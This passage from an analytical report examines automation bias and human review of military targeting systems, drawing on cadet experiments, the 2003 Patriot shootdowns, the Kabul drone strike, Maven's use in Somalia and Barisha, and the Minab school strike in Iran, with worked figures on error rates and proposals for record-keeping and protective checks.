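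Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a system's output in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable. A radar operator who ignores a missile warning because the last one was false shows algorithm aversion if the system is still right more often than the operator.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the Vincennes crew as an example of people failing to trust a system that was right, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The official inquiry does not fully support this, because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. The crew misread its accurate numbers, which is a different failure from overruling a system that had identified an airliner.

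### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?*, published in May 2026, describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft on a screen. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, who had done the same task in 2022.

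Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In about nine out of ten rounds, they received advice and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said its testing and training were either extensive or still under way. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

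The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and doesn't explain why they differ. Its summary tables give 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Only the text breaks the figures down by adviser.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
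| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the analyst. The cadets did pay attention to testing, which is sensible, but it didn't help them here because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

Changing an answer to follow AI advice is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The researchers counted mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the image showed enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

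Skill might explain part of this gap, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and during practice the public got 52 per cent of the aircraft right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are probably too high. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include too many rounds for that. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, they would have had about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to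 include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. Counting those rounds as rejections would make aversion look much more common than it was.

The researchers acknowledge that a person who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the advice. They could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. They also cannot prove that West Point's training caused the cadets' better results, and sergeants, older officers or other services might do worse. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

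The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, an advantage many reviewers lack. An officer going through a target list sees the machine's answer first. Officers may also check a system less if it is nearly always right. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

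### Knowing a little about AI

The 702 people in the comparison group came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. These adults changed their answers after advice 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge better when to check.

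The results roughly followed that curve. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People also relied on advice more when the image was harder to read, and less when they had done well during practice.

These figures measure reliance on AI rather than error, so the 16 per cent could reflect better judgement about when to listen to it, or just stubbornness. Only 25 of the 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so very few were real experts. In the West Point study, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. An army therefore has some reason to worry that a short introductory course could make officers rely on AI more, but much less evidence that a longer one would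 make them better reviewers.

### What a reviewer removes from a list

Suppose software marks 100 people as fighters, and ten of them are civilians. A reviewer catches three of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 90 real fighters:

Civilians left on the list = 10 − 3 = 7

Fighters left on the list = 90 − 4.5 = 85.5

Share of the list that is wrong = 7 ÷ (7 + 85.5) = 7.6 per cent

(The half-fighter comes from averaging over many lists.) Review has lowered the error rate from 10 to 7.6 per cent. This is a useful reduction, but an army could truthfully report that a human approved every target on a list that still included seven of the ten civilians.

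| What the reviewer does | Civilians left | Fighters left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Catches 3 civilians, rejects 5% of fighters | 7 | 85.5 | 7.6% |
| Rejects 30% of people at random | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| Catches 8 civilians, rejects 5% of fighters | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% |

Reviewers who rejected people at random, without reading any files, would still remove three civilians from the list. This would spare those civilians only because the army would attack fewer people. The people still on the list would be no more likely to be fighters than before. An army that counted only the mistakes its reviewers caught could not tell whether they had read the files carefully or rejected people at random.

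### Reviewers who see only the machine's evidence

The contents of the file limit how many mistakes a reviewer can catch. Suppose the software wrongly lists ten civilians as suspected fighters. In four cases, the records are accurate but the software misinterprets them, as with a baker who phones fighters because they buy his bread. In the other six, the records are wrong or out of date, for instance because a phone used to belong to a fighter. A careful reviewer might recognise three of the first four mistakes, but the other six files will look sound because nothing in them shows that the records are wrong.

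With more time on the same files, the reviewer could catch four civilians instead of three, leaving 6.6 per cent of the list wrong. If a new source of information, such as a camera or an informant, exposed half of the bad records, the reviewer would catch six in all, leaving 4.5 per cent wrong.

Adding reviewers does not guarantee that mistakes are caught. If three people each missed 70 per cent of mistakes independently, about a third of the mistakes would still get past all of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). If all three read the same files, their judgements would not be independent, and errors in those files would probably get past everyone.

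### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also identified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was in the missile's path. US Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The published summary did not explain why all three sites mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. But they were all part of the Patriot system, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

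Eleven days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives a detailed public summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards the Patriot crew. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

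The battery's crew lacked most of the information that could have corrected them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted form of identification, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted that definition.

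The software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying something as a missile. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation of the symbol on the screen, but their check mostly repeated evidence already used in the classification.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, and that its officials blamed the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. Several of the others, such as the software's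 criteria and the crew's training, came from decisions other people had made before that night.

The crews had good reasons to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot defended. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

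Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. A general had asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to find out how this happened. The team learned that earlier Army tests had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked, but nobody had put this into the crews' training or procedures. Over two decades, designers had gradually added automation until the crew's main job was to supervise the system. The Army still trained crews with routine drills and often gave inexperienced people the key positions.

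Kahn and colleagues note that in at least some of these cases Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to confirm each engagement, and the person confirmed a wrong identification.

### When a friendly aircraft does not answer

The US Navy gives people a larger role in identifying aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors work on each identification on an Aegis ship, and they are taught that the equipment can fail. A similar accident still happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking ships there. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

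The ship's identification system would have recognised both jets, but it was not working and the sailors on watch did not know. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that this system and the ship's data link were working properly. The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available on board.

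An identification query can go unanswered because the object is an enemy missile, because it is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or because the ship's own receiver is broken. Suppose there are 100 friendly aircraft in an area for every enemy missile. If 1 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to answer, an object that does not answer is as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If 10 per cent fail to answer, it is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft. The crew cannot judge what a missing reply means unless the display shows how well the identification equipment is working.

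### How certain an attacker should be

A reviewer needs some standard for how much certainty is enough. One method compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the target really is what the software has labelled it, then:

Expected cost of striking = (1 − p) × cost of a wrong strike

Expected cost of holding fire = p × cost of a missed target

Striking has the lower expected cost only if:

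p > cost of a wrong strike ÷ (cost of a wrong strike + cost of a missed target)

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. A battery crew who expect to die if they ignore a real missile may consider a missed target four times as bad as a wrong strike, so their threshold is 0.2.

Somebody still has to decide how many escaped fighters are as bad as one dead civilian, and the threshold for attacking should be higher if the targeted man's family is in the house. Passing the threshold does not make an attack lawful.

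The method also fails if the software is badly calibrated. In an example with 100 targets, the software gives each a probability of 0.95, a missed target counts as one unit of harm, and a wrong strike counts as 19.

| | 95 of the 100 are correct | 70 of the 100 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from striking all 100 | 5 × 19 = 95 | 30 × 19 = 570 |
| Harm from holding fire on all 100 | 95 × 1 = 95 | 70 × 1 = 70 |

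If the software is calibrated, striking and holding fire do equal harm, as they should at the threshold. If only 70 of the 100 targets are correct, striking does about eight times as much harm as holding fire, although the screen shows 0.95 in both cases. Real systems can be more overconfident than this, as the US Air Force's experimental targeting tool was in 2021. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help if the software gave the same wrong targets a score of 0.99.

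### Letting a reviewer answer "uncertain"

A reviewer can often wait before deciding whether to strike or let the target go. Suppose another hour of surveillance would settle the question, but the delay would cause half a unit of harm. With the harm values above, striking immediately is best only if 19 × (1 − p) is less than 0.5, so p must be above 0.974. Giving up on the target is best only if p is below 0.5. Between those figures, the reviewer should answer "uncertain" and keep watching. The range would be narrower if the extra hour might not settle the question.

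Neither aircraft experiment let participants answer that they could not tell. They had to choose friend or enemy even in the harder rounds, when one of the three features was completely hidden and they could not fully check the advice. The experiments therefore do not show how often people would have given that answer.

A reviewer's answer of "uncertain" protects people only if it leads somebody to hold fire. The Gettysburg fired at two jets labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Marine Corps Times. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, instructed crews who were short of time to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if they could not get the correct reply, and under a rule like that, "uncertain" would have the same effect as "hostile".

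### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Explaining an AI's advice does not always make its mistakes easier to spot, though designers sometimes hope it will. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested this with people whose first choice differed from the AI's suggestion. Among those with no experience of AI who read a text explanation, 76.7 per cent switched when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent switched when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience did better, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. A reviewer who is new to AI could therefore read the reasons for a score carefully and still catch few mistakes.

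The evidence on training is weaker but more encouraging. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to attend, so training may not explain the difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which the most effective designs made people check the output themselves. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", so that crews would get practice with false alarms. No published study seems to compare crews with and without that training.

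The case for independent sources and more time comes mainly from accident inquiries. British investigators thought the Patriot crew would probably have recognised the Tornado if they had known more about the surrounding airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm after take-off that a controller could read its identification signal, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of transponder failure. These are sensible remedies for that accident, but we cannot tell from an inquiry how many other mistakes they would prevent.

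A minimum review time is easiest to apply to planned attacks. It could rule out the 20-second checks reported for Lavender (*What is Human in Judgment?* says reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect), but it would not help a battery that has one minute before a missile arrives. Extra time also does not help people who do not doubt the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, even though there was substantial evidence that the system was at fault and nobody had to decide within a minute.

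Tests under realistic conditions can find problems before a war, as the Army's tests of Patriot did, but the crews have to hear about the results. The tests also need a realistic mix of targets. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles in 2003 at 4,000 to 1. In a trial with equal numbers of each, a system that would shoot down friendly aircraft in a real campaign might produce no false alarms. Tests should also include broken transponders, missing radio links and ordinary crews at the controls.

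No published trial seems to have tested, with military reviewers, thresholds based on the harm each kind of error would do, an "uncertain" option, or a record of disagreements. Of these, the record would be the most useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes. It could contain the software's answer, the reviewer's own answer before seeing it, the final decision, and anything staff later learned about the target. An army could also plant known mistakes among the real files, provided it made sure that no planted target reached a pilot. If reviewers caught 15 out of 50, their estimated catch rate would be 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The planted mistakes would have to include second-hand phones and other bad records, because a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate how many the reviewers catch in real files.

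## What the record of strikes shows

The Patriot shootdowns killed airmen, whose own governments counted them and held inquiries. Air strikes that kill civilians are usually less well documented, and few published cases show what part software played. Judging whether software that interprets behaviour has made war safer or more dangerous for civilians also requires knowing how often people misjudge civilians without it.

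### People misreading video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and intelligence suggested that the next attackers would use the same kind of car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He picked up colleagues, stopped at the office and loaded containers of water, and the people watching mistook these errands for preparations for an attack. A missile hit the car outside his home and killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

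The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks before admitting that it had killed only civilians. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war. He also reported that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

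Each of Ahmadi's stops fitted an aid worker's day at least as well as a bomber's, so eight hours of watching probably raised the observers' confidence much more than the evidence justified. Said's findings concern mistakes by people, and an army without AI could make the same ones. But a single notorious case cannot show how often people make them, which we would need to know to judge whether a machine would make fewer.

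### Maven and the Barisha strike

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, has the longest known operational history of any such system. Citing Katrina Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that American forces introduced it to the wars in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. It reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, the same month. Google, the programme's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role in military targeting, and Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone, satellite, radar and other data on one screen. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary wrote that it would become a "program of record", which secures its place across the armed forces.

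The number of strikes that Maven has assisted remains classified, so outsiders usually learn of its role in an attack years later, if at all. Manson's book revealed one such case in 2026. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) includes that case alongside a survivor's account.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer called Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo,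 died.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The account of Maven's role therefore depends on Manson's reporting, and the survivor and the military still disagree about whether the men were civilians.

If both Manson and Barakat are right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the men inside as a threat. Nothing published shows that Maven labelled them as one. The detection may still have contributed to their deaths, because the vehicle might otherwise have driven on unnoticed. More accurate detection would not have helped, since the commander would still have had the same vehicle to judge. But if armed men had been inside, the same alert might have saved soldiers at the compound.

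### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether civilians fared better or worse once Maven arrived. Shabibi tried to find out for Somalia by comparing the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, using data from Airwars, which records civilian harm from local reports, military statements and other sources. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

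| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths went with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the later strikes would have killed about 60:

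153 × 25 ÷ 64 = 60

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk to civilians had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two proportions about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too big to be due to chance, but it has several possible causes.

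The strongest alternative explanation to Maven is a change in the rules. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed an earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) describes air strikes as infrequent before the directive and far more common after it. Shabibi acknowledges the change, and adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

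The timing also favours this explanation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose count is preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, recorded at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before. Maven reached Baledogle near the end of that first year, so strikes had started rising without it, although it may have helped to sustain or increase the rise. Shabibi points out that a system built to find more targets and speed up attacks would be expected to lead to more strikes.

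At least one of the later mistakes closely resembles the one in Kabul. In April 2018, an American task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child whom it had mistaken for one adult man. The Intercept (2023) attributes the mistake to Americans misreading what they saw during a rushed attack under the looser rules. The strike is counted in the total for the period after Maven arrived, but its date is not evidence that Maven was involved.

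The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Looser targeting standards may widen such gaps, because the military may count more of the dead as combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a different organisation collected some of the later data. If one searched local reports more thoroughly than the other, the figures would change without any change in the strikes.

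A better comparison would hold the rules constant. Researchers could compare March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven was not yet in use, with the following year, though there might be too few strikes for a clear answer. Yemen, where strikes also rose in 2017, could be a second comparison if the Pentagon disclosed when it deployed Maven there.

Shabibi's figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia much safer, because the share that harmed civilians did not fall. The developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have worked better there than in most countries. But looser rules could have hidden an improvement if harm rose less than it would have without the software. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, though the comparison does not establish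 that AI increased it either.

Palantir replied to Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. That may be true, but supporting the claim would require the same missing information about which strikes used Maven.

### A school with a military label

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran. Military Times reports that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. Some accounts describe Claude, the language model built into Maven, as ranking targets by importance, while others describe it as mainly summarising documents.

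One of the targets on that first day, 28 February 2026, was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to a United Nations mission, Tomahawk missiles killed 157 people there, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

The mistake in Minab was about what a building was for, not about how to interpret behaviour such as a driver's errands or a pilot's flight path. As with the second-hand phone that still carries its previous owner's name, a label that was once right had gone out of date. The building was a school on land that had been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence, still labelled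 it a military target.

Early reports blamed people and their records. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated data but had not yet established who had failed to check it. The Washington Post, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti (2026) made this argument most fully in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In this account, the compound had probably been on a list American staff had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new satellite images, they had little reason to doubt its label.

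An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. The military also has an optional step, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

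Bloomberg's September account, summarised by The New Indian Express, drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. It still gave the outdated record as the main cause but added reliance on AI as a factor. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Some staff expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence. The team at US Central Command that works to reduce civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders did review it, and all were highly confident that it was correctly labelled as military.

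Their agreement was weak evidence if they all relied on the same entry, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003. Maven could also have made the label look more reliable than it was, because a target shown in a modern system beside fresh satellite and radar data does not look like an uncorrected entry from an old database.

The early and late accounts are consistent on the main point, that people kept the wrong record and approved the attack. They differ over whether the software played a part. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company may be right about its duties, but users may still have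 thought the software was checking the data. If Maven's designers had left that job to the staff, the data would then have gone unchecked.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a third account, from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether these warnings concerned the school in particular or old entries in general. If they covered the school's entry, staff had a reason to check it again, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse. That would be close to the opposite of automation bias, because staff would have overridden the software's warnings while accepting its target.

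The only public official finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the building and had been reckless in not verifying what it was. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

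The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Somebody may therefore have had a current reason for choosing the site, so a forgotten database entry may not fully explain the strike. Both could have contributed, since an old label could have made a report about a commander seem plausible, and the report could have made the label seem up to date. Where the report came from and whether software helped produce it are not public.

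Pentagon investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In the report, an official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In June, Trump cited an investigation when he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry by late October, leaving AI's role unresolved. So far, it is well established that the label was out of date. Officials have reported heavy reliance on Maven, but outsiders cannot question them, and whether Maven was responsible is disputed.

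### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Albergotti draws the hopeful lesson from Minab that software could run an internet search on every target. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, so a search would have found it, but people failed to make that search for this one target among more than 1,000. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

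An invented example shows how little work this might take. Suppose that five of 1,000 buildings on a target list have become schools or clinics. The check finds four of them, and also queries 8 per cent of the other 995 because of errors on the maps:

Files to reopen = 4 + 80 = 84

At half an hour per file, seven analysts could finish the 42 hours of work in six hours. Most of the queries would be false alarms, but checking each one would take only half an hour, and a miss could kill a hundred people. This balance is far better than in a system that marks people for attack, where a false alarm may itself kill somebody.

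The check would miss the fifth building, and reviewers might trust that file more because it had passed. An enemy that knew about the check could add a false school to a public map, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look without automatically cancelling the target. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, staff already had warnings and did not act on them. Another warning would help only if the attack could not go ahead until somebody had answered it.

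The broader case for protective AI predates the war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), by researchers at the American defence research organisation CNA, drew on analyses of several thousand incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. It suggested four functions for armed forces to start with.

| Function | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
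| Watch the area around a target for people arriving | The crew concentrates on the target and misses a passer-by |
| Compare the images used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones | Staff overlook a change, such as extra vehicles beside a building |
| Check that a tracked vehicle is still the same one | The crew switches to a civilian car without noticing |
| Recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross | The crew overlooks the symbol |

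The functions are simpler for a machine than judging intent or membership, because software can detect that somebody has walked into a courtyard without working out why. The researchers considered a strike in Kabul and found that such tools might have helped to prevent it. The first function fits that case best, because a child did appear before the launch. But with about two minutes left, the software would have had to find a small figure quickly, and the crew would have had to stop. The alert also would not have corrected the main mistake, which was the crew's belief that Ahmadi was a bomber.

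Of the four functions, the second comes closest to one that would have helped at Minab. A comparison of images from before 2013 with recent ones could have revealed the new wall and the playground. Even the imagery used for the strike, which The New York Times reported was seven years old, should have been recent enough to show them. None of the four would clearly have helped at Barisha, where the software had already drawn attention to the vehicle and the commander needed to know who was in it.

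The people making these arguments already knew what the crews had missed. A fair test would run the tools on many old target files, including ones without errors, and count false alarms as well as errors caught. The Australian armed forces have tested the recognition of protected symbols in field experiments, but there seem to be no published operational trials of the other functions.

Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that armed forces were acquiring technology for its value in protecting civilians. They noted that precision-guided weapons, often praised for sparing civilians, were bought to hit military targets more effectively and do not help when the attacker has mistaken civilians for a target. By the UN mission's account, this happened at Minab, where the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Palantir has since developed features for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind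 a target for anything that might rule it out. This suggests that the technical obstacle to building such checks was modest, but it does not show that the features work or that commanders will wait for their results.

As with Lavender, faster targeting could outweigh a gain in accuracy. If protective software cuts civilian deaths per strike by a third but the number of strikes doubles, total civilian deaths still rise by a third (2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33).

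### Records that would settle the question

To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers need to know which strikes used it and how. For each strike, an army would have to record whether software nominated the target, detected it or only displayed it, what the output was, and what people added or changed. A label of "AI used" would group Barisha, where Maven reportedly spotted a vehicle, with a strike where a language model summarised a document. The record should also include the rules in force and the rank of the person who approved the attack, because otherwise a change like the one in Somalia in 2017 would again obscure the result.

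The same file would also have to cover attacks that did not happen. If an alert leads a crew to hold fire, nobody dies and no monitoring group hears of it. Lists of strikes can therefore include harm that software contributed to while omitting much of the harm it prevented. Armies would need to log each withdrawn target and the reason for withdrawing it. They would also need to let outsiders examine a random sample, because withdrawing a target does not always save a civilian.

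To find out who died, investigators would also need to visit or interview people at a random selection of strike sites, including those where nobody had complained, because families in areas under an armed group's control may have no safe way to report a death. The record is getting worse in this respect. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

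Even with complete records, researchers would need a long time to detect a modest effect. Suppose that 20 in 100 strikes harm civilians, and that protective software would cut that to 15 in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it. At the 2026 rate of strikes in Somalia, reaching that total would take about 16 years.

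Mistakes in target files are easier to study than deaths, because they are more common and staff can find them before anyone fires. An army could run an automatic cross-check on a randomly chosen half of its files, then have a separate team examine every file thoroughly and compare how many bad entries remained in each half. Before any attack, the army would correct every mistake the team found, so the trial would put no civilian at extra risk. The trial would measure stale labels well, but it would be less useful for cases like Kabul, where the file depended on how people had interpreted a man's behaviour, because a second team might interpret it the same way.

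The Pentagon already has some of the evidence in its inquiry into Minab and its second review of Barisha, and could publish both with the names of sources removed. The Minab inquiry might establish whether staff had relied on Maven to catch an old label. The Barisha review might show what appeared on the screen when Maven detected the vehicle, and what else the commander knew before calling in the helicopters.
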